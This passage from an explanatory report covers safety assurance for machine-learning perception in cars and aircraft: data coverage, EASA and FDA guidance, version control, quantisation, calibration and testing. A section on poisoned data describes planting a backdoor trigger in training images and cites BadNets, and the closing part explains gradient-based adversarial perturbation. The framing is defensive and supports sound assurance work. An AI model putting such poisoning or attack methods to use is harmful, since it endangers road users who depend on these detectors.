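Random collection finds rare weaknesses slowly, because most new images show things the network already handles. Dietterich describes a more targeted method, in which developers train the network on an initial set of real data and build a simulator. They then fit a second, simpler model that estimates where the network is likely to fail and how uncertain that estimate is, and use it to help choose the next batch of cases to simulate. They retrain the network and repeat these steps until they have covered the domain, especially its hazardous parts, well enough.

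One example is AdvSim, an experiment by Wang and colleagues that Dietterich summarises. They started with recordings of real traffic, including the path of an expert driver, the movements of other road users, a map, and lidar data (distances measured with laser light). A program chose one or more other vehicles and changed how they accelerated and turned. It simulated what the lidar would have recorded in the altered scene, ran the complete driving system on it, and scored the result for collisions, traffic violations and passenger discomfort. After many attempts, it kept the change that produced the worst score.

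According to Dietterich, this search raised the number of collisions by 376 percent. The driving system also became less accurate at perceiving other road users and predicting their movements. Wang and colleagues then retrained it on the original data and the hard cases, and collisions fell to 17.7 percent of cases.

The search is practical because it changes how vehicles behave, which leaves far fewer possibilities to try than changing the sensor data in every possible way. This choice also limits what AdvSim can find, since altering the path of a lorry won't reveal that the network overlooks wheelchairs. The 17.7 percent can't serve as an estimate of risk, because the program was designed to find dangerous situations and the collision rate in normal driving is much lower. Dietterich leaves open how far the rate would fall with more rounds. Developers would have to search again after each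 round anyway, because the retrained network may have different weak points.

### Behaviour between the data points

Even a large data set consists of separate examples, and the car will mostly meet situations that lie between them. The National Academies committee says that safety depends on assuming a kind of smoothness. If the network detects a pedestrian at 20 m and at 30 m, it should also detect the same pedestrian at 25 m, but some learned models do not behave this way.

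Dietterich proposes checking the assumption directly. For two neighbouring training examples x₁ and x₂, developers would find the largest value of

| f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |

as α goes from 0 to 1. Here f is the network's output, and the expression measures how far the network departs from a straight line between the two examples. If the network gives a pedestrian a score of 0.98 at 20 m and 0.94 at 30 m, the straight line gives 0.96 at 25 m. A network that actually outputs 0.40 there has a gap of 0.56. The developers would generate a new example at that point, add its correct answer to the training data, and retrain until they could find no more such gaps.

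Blending two photographs pixel by pixel produces a double exposure, so Dietterich suggests, as a thesis topic, interpolating between descriptions of scenes, such as the distance and speed of the pedestrian, and then simulating the result. He warns that existing methods for finding the largest gap may not scale to large networks. A small gap shows only that the network is smooth. If a pedestrian passes behind a tree between the two positions, the right output changes sharply, and a smooth network would be wrong.

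### Simulated scenes

Several of these methods depend on simulation, and so does any data set that includes children running in front of cars. Developers can alter existing images by rotating or cropping them, or generate new ones from a computer model. The National Academies committee says that generative models, which learn to produce new images from existing ones, can also help. But these models depend on the coverage of their own training data, and may produce poor images of wheelchair users, for example, if that data included few of them.

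Developers can test a simulator by recreating real scenes in it and comparing how the network responds to both versions. If the network detects 99 percent of the simulated pedestrians but only 95 percent of the real ones, the simulator leaves out something that affects detection. Developers can make this comparison only for scenes they can safely film, which are the ones where they least need a simulator. For scenes too dangerous to film, such as a child in front of a moving car, they have to assume that the simulator is about as accurate as it was in the scenes they could check.

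A simulator can cover every listed factor and still lack variety. For example, SMIRK's simulator would use only one radar signature for pedestrians even if it generated a million more scenes.

### Wrong labels

Scattered labelling mistakes, such as forgetting to draw a box around a person, are often tolerable in training data, and Condurache thinks a limited number can arguably even help. In test data, however, they limit how low an error rate developers can measure. If one label in 100 is wrong, even a perfect network appears to make a mistake on one case in 100, so developers cannot use that test to confirm an error rate of one in 1,000.

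Consistent labelling mistakes are more dangerous than scattered ones. If annotators tend to overlook people standing in deep shade, the network learns to ignore those people, and the test doesn't count them as missed because they are unlabelled there too. The network can then get an excellent score while failing to detect a whole group of pedestrians. More data from the same annotators would not help, but a separate team working from its own instructions might notice the problem, particularly if it had other evidence of where people were, such as lidar data.

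### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators in describing what developers should show about their data. The second issue of its *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. It sets objectives for learning assurance, EASA's term for the planned activities that show a model learned correctly from adequate data. Applicants should collect data in line with the operational design domain, check the labels against written requirements, and divide the data into three independent sets for training, tuning during training, and the final test. They should also verify that each set is complete and representative.

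To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells, one for each combination of the factors' values, and counting the data points in each. Ten factors that each take five values give almost ten million cells, so a million images would leave nearly 90 percent of them empty even if no two images fell into the same cell. If the applicant allows only two values for each factor, there are 1,024 cells and a million images could fill them all, but light, for example, could then be recorded only as day or night. Whether the data look complete therefore depends heavily on how finely the applicant divides the domain. EASA accepts that the assessment must be made case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert judgement.

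Representativeness is easier to check for simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or the brightness of an image. Standard statistical tests can compare the distribution of these quantities in the data with the distribution expected in use. EASA wants applicants to set the requirements for these tests in advance, so that they don't pick a test because the data pass it. It also warns that such quantities may not describe images in enough detail, since nobody can list every possible background.

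EASA asks for both completeness and representativeness in all three data sets, which is awkward for a developer who has deliberately added rare cases to the training data. The developer could treat the enriched proportions as the intended ones for training and keep realistic proportions for the test, but would then have to justify both choices. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, raises the more basic difficulty that EASA states what properties the description of an operational design domain should have but not what format or method developers should use, although all the other data requirements build on that description.

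None of this is binding yet. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists two later documents, both proposals: a set of detailed specifications from November 2025 and a third issue of the *Concept Paper* from June 2026.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA also commissioned research into whether anyone could meet such objectives in practice. Among other things, it asked for "guarantees" on the completeness and representativeness of data. The European Union funded the project. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis worked on it for two years and reported the results in the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024).

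The consortium reviewed more than 80 publications and tools and found more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. It tried the most promising methods on small data sets, then on larger ones that its researchers knew well, and finally on three aviation tasks. The first was transcribing air traffic controllers' radio instructions despite noise and differing accents. The second was finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The third was training a neural network to reproduce the large lookup tables used by ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones.

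The methods gave some useful results for images and tables of numbers, but none for speech. No method could isolate the effect of even a few of the fifteen or so factors, partly because most of the tools had been built for other purposes. The MLEAP Consortium calls the information from all the methods "fuzzy", says it needs rigorous expert analysis, and concludes that no single method is enough. The consortium also tried two remedies for unbalanced data in the ACAS Xu task, but neither clearly improved the network's performance on new inputs.

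The consortium rejected few of the methods and considers them valuable for organising an assessment. It recommends using the operational design domain to decide in advance which data to collect, and then using the trained model's errors to find what is missing. This is sensible advice, but a safety case can use these methods only to show that the developers looked for gaps competently, not that no gaps remain.

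### The open-world objection

Critics can argue that no catalogue will ever be complete. The National Academies committee calls many of the relevant environments open worlds, because new things keep appearing in them even when the system stays inside its domain. Dietterich's example is the Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel in the middle. A catalogue of road users made before it was invented would not have included its riders.

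A related objection is that the network's input is pixels rather than the named factors. A colour image with a million pixels can take about 10^7,200,000 different values, whereas the example with ten factors has fewer than ten million scenes. Each scene therefore corresponds to a vast number of possible images, and two images that match on every factor may still differ in a way that affects the network's output. SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker is probably an example, since the training images covered the required angles and distances but not clothes like his.

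The pixel count exaggerates the problem somewhat, because nearly all of those possible images are noise that no camera will record, but the problem remains. In Finding 3-7, the National Academies committee says that the validity of learned components depends on the assumption that the training data vary in all the important ways that new inputs will. Developers can't check this assumption before the system is in use. They also can't collect a sample of surprises in advance, because they will normally train on any new example they find, and then it is no longer new.

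Developers have three replies, and each of them helps up to a point.

Developers can narrow the domain. A robot in a fenced-off part of a warehouse encounters far fewer kinds of objects than a car in a city. ACAS Xu is an extreme case, because its lookup tables have a finite number of entries and developers can test the network on every one. Condurache thinks that developers can collect enough data in a limited number of rounds if the problem doesn't vary much. For a car on public roads, the rules can restrict the place, the weather and the speed, but they can't control who steps off the pavement. Excluding more conditions also makes the system less useful.

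**Developers can show that unseen cases become rarer as the data grow.** Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind as roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Suppose a fleet of cars records a million encounters with road users, and 50 kinds of road user appear only once. The chance that the next encounter involves a new kind is about 50 in a million, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. If 60 kinds appear only once after four million encounters, the chance has fallen to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

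This estimate is at least a starting point for P(inside but uncovered), which Kläs and colleagues could not estimate. It is probably too low, because a cautious developer would also count as uncovered any kind with too few examples to learn from, such as one that appears only once or twice in the data. The estimate works only for encounters sampled as they occur on the road, so developers can't calculate it from a data set to which they have added rare cases. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a kind, and may sort people by age and posture when the network is sensitive to their clothing. Nor can the method show that the probability is very small, because even a single kind seen once in a million encounters gives an estimate of one in a million.

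The estimate also assumes that the world stays the same, but new vehicles such as the Onewheel appear. Condurache therefore proposes to keep sampling for as long as the system is in use. He describes fleets of cars that compare the human driver's reactions with what the automated system would have done, and send back the cases in which the two differ. Condurache, who works for the car supplier Bosch, concludes that machine learning can "definitely" be used in safety-critical applications, given proper care with the data. He argues for continuous sampling but doesn't test it. The comparison also needs a human driver, so it can't be made once the car drives itself, when missing a pedestrian is most dangerous.

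**Developers can have independent teams specify the data.** The National Academies committee recommends that the people who verify the system write their own data requirements, and it regards agreement between separate teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Developers can also estimate how many scenarios the teams have missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. If one team lists 80 scenarios, another lists 75, and 60 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 75 / 60 = 100. Together the teams have found 95, so about five are still missing.

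That calculation assumes that the second team is as likely to find a scenario the first team missed as one it found. But engineers with the same training and the same accident reports tend to think of the same scenarios and overlook the same ones. Their lists then overlap more, which makes the estimate of missing scenarios too low. Teams with different backgrounds, for instance one that includes road workers or wheelchair users, would make a better check, though they still couldn't list situations that don't exist yet.

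The National Academies committee accepts that a system operating in an open world will meet some situations its data did not cover. It therefore asks for a permanent loop in which the system detects unfamiliar things while it runs, and developers collect examples of them, retrain the machine-learning component and adjust the rest of the system. A developer who follows this advice will regularly replace the model, so the one in use will no longer be the one originally tested.

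## Controlling how the model is built, changed and installed

Development controls are meant to keep the safety case matched to the model in use. They let developers show which data, code and settings produced a model, and that the model they tested is the one they installed. Suppose a team tests its pedestrian detector, then corrects some labels and retrains the network. An engineer later copies a file with a confusing name onto the cars' computers. The safety case may now describe a network that no car uses, even though nobody was reckless.

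### What a controlled development environment contains

The most basic control is to give every data set, program and trained model a version number, and to keep the old versions. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its *Concept Paper*, applies this to the collected data, the training, tuning and test sets, and the tools that transformed the data. Without versions, a team that sees its miss rate double can't tell whether the cause was a new label, a changed setting or a software update.

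Developers should also record each image's provenance, meaning where it came from, who labelled it, under which instructions, and how it was processed. If they discover that a camera was out of focus for a week, they can then find the images it took that week and remove them. EASA asks for an unambiguous trace from the finished data sets back to the source, with every operation along the way reproducible.

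A camera that takes ten images a second produces long runs of nearly identical pictures. If these are split at random, almost the same frame can end up in both the training set and the test set. For safety-related uses, EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the other sets, but two neighbouring frames count as different data points and so would meet this requirement. To keep test data out of training, developers therefore have to split the images by journey, place or person.

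A test set also becomes less reliable as it is reused. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that each miss 2 percent of pedestrians, and tries all of them on the same 1,000 test images. The number of misses will vary by chance around 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If the networks make their mistakes independently, the one with the best score will miss only about 12, and the team will report a miss rate of 1.2 percent for a network whose true rate is 2 percent. (Real networks share many of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.) The test set therefore needs a custodian outside the development team, who releases results rather than images and logs each use. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set, so that the applicant needs a new one.

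Training should also be repeatable. It starts from random numbers, and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Recording and reusing the starting numbers and software versions removes much of this variation. It also helps to train several times from different starting points. If four runs give miss rates near 1 percent and a fifth gives 4 percent, the method is too sensitive to its starting point, and a good result from it is partly luck. EASA asks for evidence that training is reproducible and for an analysis of how noise, wrong labels and different starting values affect the result.

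The more the safety case relies on a tool, the more checking the tool needs. In its paper for the September 2026 conference, EASA says that a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A fault in the training software will often produce a worse model, which the tests can catch. A fault in the program that scores the tests is more dangerous. If the program skips images it can't open and doesn't report this, and most of those images are dark, the network's results at night will look better than they are.

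Finally, the developers freeze the model before approval. They stop all changes, store the file and compute a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file. The factory can compute the hash again before installation and compare the two, which would have caught the mistake in June.

### The W-shaped process

EASA adds a second dip to the V that engineers draw for conventional development, which turns it into a W. The line descends from requirements to training, climbs to the verification of the trained model, descends again to its implementation on the target computer, and climbs once more to the verification of the installed model. The steps are as follows:

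1. **Planning.** The applicant describes how it will meet each later objective.
2. **Requirements.** The team works out what the component must do, describes the conditions it will work in, and sets quality requirements for the data. Experts review these for errors and omissions.
3. **Data management.** The team collects, labels and cleans the data, then divides them into training, tuning and test sets.
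4. **Learning management.** Before training begins, the team chooses the type of network, the learning algorithm and the loss, and records the performance it expects on each data set. It can't then quietly lower the target to fit the result.
5. **Training.** The team fits the model, checks it on the tuning set, and repeats this until the model performs as required.
6. **Verification of the trained model.** The team runs the test set, then checks the model with sensor noise, with bad weather, with unfamiliar inputs and with inputs chosen to mislead it.
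7. **Implementation.** Engineers convert the model into software or hardware for the target computer.
8. **Verification of the installed model.** They repeat the tests of performance, stability and robustness there, and connect the component to its sensors.
9. **A check of the checks.** The applicant confirms that the tests covered every requirement and every pair of parameters in the operational design domain, and that the data sets were adequate.
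10. **Verification in the whole system.** This uses conventional methods.

The steps don't always run in order, because a poor result at step 6 can send the team back to step 3 or 4. The early choices also create new requirements not traced to the system as a whole. For instance, if the team shrinks all images to save time, distant pedestrians may cover only a few pixels. EASA asks the applicant to pass such requirements back to the people doing the safety assessment, who may find that those requirements create a new hazard.

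One objective is hard to meet at present. EASA wants applicants to give a "generalisation bound", a mathematical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than it did in development. It concedes that for large neural networks such limits often require an unreasonable amount of training data, as the formula for sizing a data set did for SMIRK's detector. Applicants can instead derive a limit from the results on a large test set, but then it is even more important that this set is independent.

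### Why the installed model needs its own verification

Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers that store each of its adjustable numbers, or weights, in 32 bits. The computer in a car has less memory and must respond quickly, so they often round the weights to 8 bits, which is called quantisation. For a detector with 7.5 million weights, like the one in SMIRK, this cuts their storage from 30 megabytes to 7.5.

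An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, and rounding shifts a weight by up to 0.004. One unit of the network might multiply 1,000 inputs by their weights and add up the results. If every input equals 1 and the rounding errors are independent, most of them cancel and the sum is typically off by about 0.07. If every error were as large as possible and in the same direction, the sum would be off by almost 4. These errors carry into later layers, which add more. A pedestrian who scored 0.51 on the training computer might score 0.49 in the car, and if the threshold is 0.50, the car won't brake.

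The average result can hide this. Suppose the original and the rounded network each miss 100 of 10,000 pedestrians in the test set. The rounded one may still miss 30 people whom the original detected, and detect 30 whom the original missed. If most of the newly missed people use wheelchairs and most of the newly detected people don't, the car has become more dangerous for wheelchair users even though the overall miss rate is unchanged. Developers therefore need to compare the two networks image by image, and separately for each scenario. EASA wants applicants to set the permitted differences beforehand, explain any change in performance, and show that the conversion has preserved the properties they established for the trained model.

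EASA expects the applicant to deal with any optimisation that may affect the model's behaviour, such as quantisation or the removal of unimportant weights, during training and validation, so that the verification at step 6 includes its effects. The implementation stage is reserved for conversions that leave behaviour unchanged within the agreed tolerances. The boundary is not entirely clear, because EASA's examples of permitted conversions include the choice of fixed-point arithmetic, which, like quantisation, can introduce rounding.

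Even if its weights aren't rounded, a model can give different results on a different machine, because mathematical libraries and processors don't all calculate the same way. EASA asks for an analysis of these differences unless the applicant verifies all of the model's properties on the target computer. It adds that existing guidance doesn't account for some features of graphics processors, such as work whose order or timing varies between runs, and that these features will need their own guidance.

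### Poisoned data and compromised models

The controls described so far deal mostly with honest mistakes. An attacker can also interfere with development, for example through data poisoning, which means deliberately altering training data to change what a model learns. Suppose an attacker adds 50 pictures of people carrying a particular yellow bag to a set of 100,000, and leaves these people unlabelled. The network may learn to ignore anyone with that bag. Its test results barely change, because it still detects everyone else and the test set contains no such bags. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the bag its trigger.

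A model built from a pretrained network can inherit a backdoor from it. Developers often start from a network that somebody else has trained on a large collection of images, and then adjust it with their own. This works because the early layers detect edges and colours that are useful for many tasks. Developers commonly leave those layers unchanged, so a backdoor there may survive. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a traffic-sign network that read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a certain sticker. They also took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained it for another task, and the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25 percent on average.

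Provenance controls stop some of these attacks. If the developers record a hash of each image when it arrives, they can detect any later change to the stored copy. Signed deliveries make it harder for an outsider to substitute a different data set or model. If the team later learns that a supplier was compromised, it can use its records to identify which images to remove and which models to retrain.

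But these controls cover only what happens after the record begins. If an image was poisoned before it was hashed, its hash will still match at later checks. An employee with permission to edit labels can make a malicious change that is completely and accurately recorded, and the record helps only if somebody reviews it. For data from outside, such as open-source collections, EASA lets applicants treat a later point in the chain as the origin, as long as they explain how the source was managed up to that point. This is realistic, but applicants may have to trust another organisation's account of part of the history.

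Purchased models are even harder to control. EASA asks applicants to check that the model suits its new task and conditions, to switch off functions they don't use, and to verify it with their own test set. But applicants may rely on the supplier's documentation, if it is sufficient, for several objectives concerning the original training. A supplier who doesn't know about a backdoor can't document it, and the buyer's test set is unlikely to contain the trigger. Searching a finished model for hidden triggers is part of testing, and it is also difficult because the testers don't know what to look for.

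General security standards have begun to cover these risks. ETSI EN 304 223 lists data poisoning among the risks specific to AI and sets out 13 principles for managing security from design to retirement, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). The standard is a baseline for AI in general, so a car maker would still have to work out what a successful attack could do to its brakes.

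### Changing an approved model

When developers retrain a network on 5,000 extra pictures of wheelchair users, every weight can change, including those that helped the network detect people in dark clothes. The overall miss rate might fall from 1.0 to 0.9 percent while the rate for people in dark clothes rises from 2 to 5 percent. Nobody can trace what each changed weight affects the way engineers can with changed lines of code, so the developers have to repeat the tests for everything the network could do before.

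The monitors may need new tests too. A developer who chose a monitor's alarm threshold to suit the old network's mistakes does not know how many of the new network's mistakes the monitor will catch. Some other parts of the safety case, such as the hazard analysis and the data requirements, still hold if the car and its use haven't changed.

EASA works through four ways of reusing an approved model, and lists the objectives that apply again in each:

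| Change | Example | Evidence the applicant can mostly keep | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New place | A function approved at one airport moves to another | Choice of model and training method | Data for the new conditions; verification of the trained and installed models |
| New task | A model that detects aircraft must also detect drones | Very little | Nearly everything |
| New training software | The developers move to a newer version | Data | Training; verification of the trained and installed models |
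| New onboard computer | The supplier replaces a processor | Data and training | Implementation; verification of the installed model |

Every change requires a review of the checks themselves. The table has no separate row for the most ordinary change to a pedestrian detector, retraining it on more examples for the same task in the same streets. By the same logic, retraining would mean repeating every step from the data onwards.

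Such repetition is expensive, and if each update also needs a new approval, a developer may leave a known weakness in place for months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without a new application. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI in December 2024.

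A plan has three parts. A description lists the intended changes. A protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, and which results it must achieve. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. For software that finds bleeding in brain scans, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version detects at least 95 percent of bleeds on a protected test set and does no worse on the old scanners. If the new version fails either requirement, the manufacturer must not release it under the plan. The plan would not cover extending the software from adults to children, which would normally need a new application.

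The regulator thus reviews the method of change once, and the tests in the protocol replace later reviews. A badly chosen test can let a device get worse with each update. Suppose the protocol allows each version's detection rate to be up to half a percentage point lower than the previous version's. After ten updates, a device that began at 95 percent could have fallen to 90 percent without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the one the FDA originally reviewed prevents this. The manufacturer also needs fresh test data from time to time, because a test set becomes less reliable when it is reused across many updates, just as it does across many training runs.

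### Systems that learn during use

A few systems keep adjusting their weights while they operate. A car could, in principle, learn from every street it drives along and adapt to new situations at once, but there would be no frozen model to test. If 10,000 cars learned separately, there would soon be 10,000 different networks, each with its own weaknesses, and none would be the approved one. Anyone who could influence what a car sees could also influence what it learns, without access to the developer's computers.

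EASA says it will not accept applications for systems that learn in operation at this stage, and asks applicants to confirm that theirs cannot. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and will start with models that stay fixed after deployment (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). The FDA is more flexible. Its guidance allows a change control plan to include automatic updates if the manufacturer describes them and shows how it will keep them safe.

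For a car, the loop of collecting data and retraining that the National Academies committee asks for is easier to defend, as long as the developers repeat the tests and send every car the same new version. This is slower, and the cars will keep failing to recognise the same things until the update arrives. Until then, developers may have to exclude the conditions in which this happens from the operational design domain.

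### Where the rules stand

Aviation has the most detailed proposals, but they had not become rules as of October 2026. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which is how the agency puts draft rules out for comment. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the notice covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the agency as still moving towards these more specific requirements.

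The proposed third issue of the *Concept Paper* came out on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge) and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. It is guidance rather than law. While the rules are unfinished, EASA handles early applications by writing conditions for each project. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA as working from individual applications towards general standards.

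Industry is writing its own standard for aircraft and air traffic systems through a joint committee of EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, and the engineering body SAE International. The standard is known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation, reports that the first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. It gave June 2026 as the target for publication, a date the committee has missed. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the standard as still in development, and EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

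The draft also covers less than its title suggests. SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It leaves out information security, so it offers little help against poisoning. Most importantly, it stops at assurance level C, so developers can't use it for a component that the safety analysis places at level A or B, the levels for the most serious failures. EASA sets the same initial limit and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, does not allow a lower level merely because the learned component is one part of a larger system. The planned aviation rules therefore do not yet offer a route to approval for learned components at levels A and B.

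Cars already have a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence, ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. It builds on the existing car standards for malfunctions (ISO 26262) and for hazards that arise without a fault (ISO 21448), and covers requirements, data, verification, the safety argument and monitoring after release. ISO can publish a publicly available specification (PAS) faster and with less agreement than a full international standard. Following ISO/PAS 8800 is good evidence of care, but does not by itself permit a manufacturer to sell a car.

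### Whether a good process proves a good product

Critics of this approach point out that a team can follow every step and still produce a dangerous network. For example, its data may be versioned, traceable and reproducible but contain no wheelchair users. For conventional aviation software, regulators can cite decades of experience in which disciplined development went together with very few fatal software errors. Learned components have no comparable record, so nobody can say how much a well-run W-shaped process reduces the rate of dangerous mistakes.

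The objection is correct but limited, and some forms of approval do invite the confusion. The first harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act concerns quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow the standard are presumed to meet the Act's requirements for a quality management system. That presumption covers how a company organises its work, not how often a particular network overlooks a pedestrian.

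Defenders of process reply that the other evidence can't be trusted without it. A miss rate of 0.1 percent means little if the developers trained on the test images, tried 20 networks and reported the one that happened to score best, or installed a different version afterwards. An assessor can't tell from the number alone whether any of this happened, but the records and the custodian's log can help to settle it. ED-324 does not rely on process alone either. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based, with safety depending on thresholds and accepted levels of error.

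SMIRK provides evidence for both sides. Its team used a recognised method and separate test data, but the monitor still had a weakness with the construction worker. The team also recorded which person appeared in which data set and published the misses for each person, so an outsider can find the problem and trace it to a likely cause in the training data.

In a safety case, evidence of a good process should therefore not substitute for a measured result. Gaps in the process can justify trusting a result less, and if the developers can't show that the installed model is the one that was tested, the assessor has no reason to accept the test at all.

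## Testing and proving properties of the trained model

Developers can test how often a trained model errs in each scenario, whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, whether it relies on irrelevant cues, and how it responds to small changes in its input. For some small networks, they can also prove that a particular mistake never happens. The National Academies committee says that methods of proof don't scale to large, deep networks, so developers of camera-based systems have to rely on testing.

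### Error rates in each scenario

Suppose a team must choose between two pedestrian detectors and tests both on the same 10,000 images (the numbers are invented):

| Scenario | Images | Network A misses | Network B misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in daylight | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 45 (0.5%) |
| Adults at night | 900 | 18 (2%) | 18 (2%) |
| Children stepping out from behind parked cars | 100 | 2 (2%) | 20 (20%) |
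| All | 10,000 | 110 (1.1%) | 83 (0.83%) |

Network B has the better average because it does well in the easiest and most common scenario, but it misses one child in five in the scenario that leaves the car the least time to react. A team that compared only the averages in the bottom row would pick the more dangerous network.

Setting a separate target for each scenario in the catalogue prevents this. Testers can also find groups that the catalogue lacks by looking for features the misses share, such as a reflective jacket. They should confirm each new group on new images, because some group will look bad by chance if they sort the same misses in enough ways. Each group also needs enough images to measure a low miss rate.

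### Calibration

Many networks attach a confidence to each answer. As a formula, calibration means that

P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p

To check this, testers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

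Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a detector gives 600 answers with 99 percent confidence, of which 570 (95 percent) are right, and 400 answers with 80 percent confidence, of which 340 (85 percent) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.044. Even with an error this small, the first group contains 30 wrong answers, where the stated confidence implies six. Other software that brakes or hands over control according to the confidence value will rely too heavily on those answers.

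Good overall calibration can also hide poor performance in one scenario. Suppose the detector gives 1,000 answers with 90 percent confidence and 900 of them are right, so its calibration on these answers is perfect. If 760 of the 800 daytime answers were right, then only 140 of the 200 nighttime answers were. The detector is wrong 30 percent of the time at night, although it still reports 90 percent confidence.

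A common repair, called temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them into confidence values. Developers choose the number using separate data. Temperature scaling can't fix the detector in the example, which needs more confidence by day and less at night, because a single number raises or lowers all the confidence values together. It also leaves the network's answers unchanged, so the network makes as many mistakes as before. If a detector draws no box around a pedestrian, it usually reports no confidence for that person, so a calibration test based on its boxes leaves out the most dangerous errors.

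### Finding shortcuts

An ordinary test set often fails to reveal that a network relies on an irrelevant cue, such as the snow behind a bear, because the test images contain the same cue. To detect this, testers have to use images in which the cue and the object appear separately.

Suppose most pedestrians in the training images were on zebra crossings. The testers cut 1,000 people out of their pictures and paste each into two new scenes, one with a crossing and one without. The network might miss 1 percent of the people in the original pictures, 2 percent on a new crossing and 9 percent on plain road. Cutting and pasting leaves traces that can confuse a network, which accounts for the rise from 1 to 2 percent. The further rise to 9 percent suggests that the network uses the stripes to find people. The testers should also try empty crossings, to see whether the network reports people who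 aren't there.

Kai Xiao and colleagues at MIT ran a similar experiment with ImageNet photographs in *Noise or Signal* (2020). Networks could often name the object from the background alone. Choosing the most misleading background for each object could make a network fail on almost nine in ten images that it had otherwise classified correctly.

Testers can alter only the cues they think of. Explanation tools can suggest others, for instance by highlighting the pixels that most affected an answer. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey led by Airbus engineers, lists four principles for such tools, including that an explanation must reflect how the algorithm really produced its output. Testers can't easily tell from a highlighted picture whether the explanation meets that condition. If the tool highlights stripes, for example,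 they should remove the stripes and see whether the answer changes.

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe, who works at NASA, doubts that explanations do much for approval. Goodloe accepts that they help developers find faults and improve the product, but finds it unclear how they contribute to assurance.

### Why neuron coverage is weak evidence

Running every line of a network's code in a test is little evidence of safety, so researchers have tried counting how many neurons the tests activate. Neurons are the small units that make up each layer. In a common design called a ReLU, a neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, in which case the neuron is active, and zero otherwise. A test set has full neuron coverage if every neuron is active for at least one input.

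Goodloe considers this easy to achieve but not very meaningful. In a network with 300 ReLU neurons, two well-chosen images might switch every neuron on once and off once. But the network's behaviour depends on which neurons are active together, and there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

No one can trace a neuron to a requirement, so an inactive neuron doesn't point to an untested requirement the way an unused branch of conventional code does. Neuron coverage also doesn't measure whether the network's answers are right, so a set of images could activate every neuron while the network missed every pedestrian in them. At best, a neuron that stays inactive throughout the tests suggests that the test set lacks some kind of image.

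Goodloe also points out that testers often have no independent way of knowing the right answer for a new input. They can partly get around this by testing relations between answers. For example, if they mirror a street scene, the detector's boxes should move to the mirrored positions, and nobody has to label the new picture. However, a detector that misses the same person in both pictures would still pass this test.

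### Small changes chosen by an attacker

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker lowers the score of the right answer. The attacker then brightens or darkens each pixel a little to lower that score, and repeats the calculation.

Small changes to an input can be enough to fool a network because their effects add up when they all push in the same direction. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 1. If a neuron multiplies each number by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results, an attacker who can change each number by 8/255 (about 0.03) can shift the sum by 3,072 × 0.03 × 0.1, or more than 9. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by less than 0.2. A network that works well with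 a noisy camera can therefore still be easy to attack.

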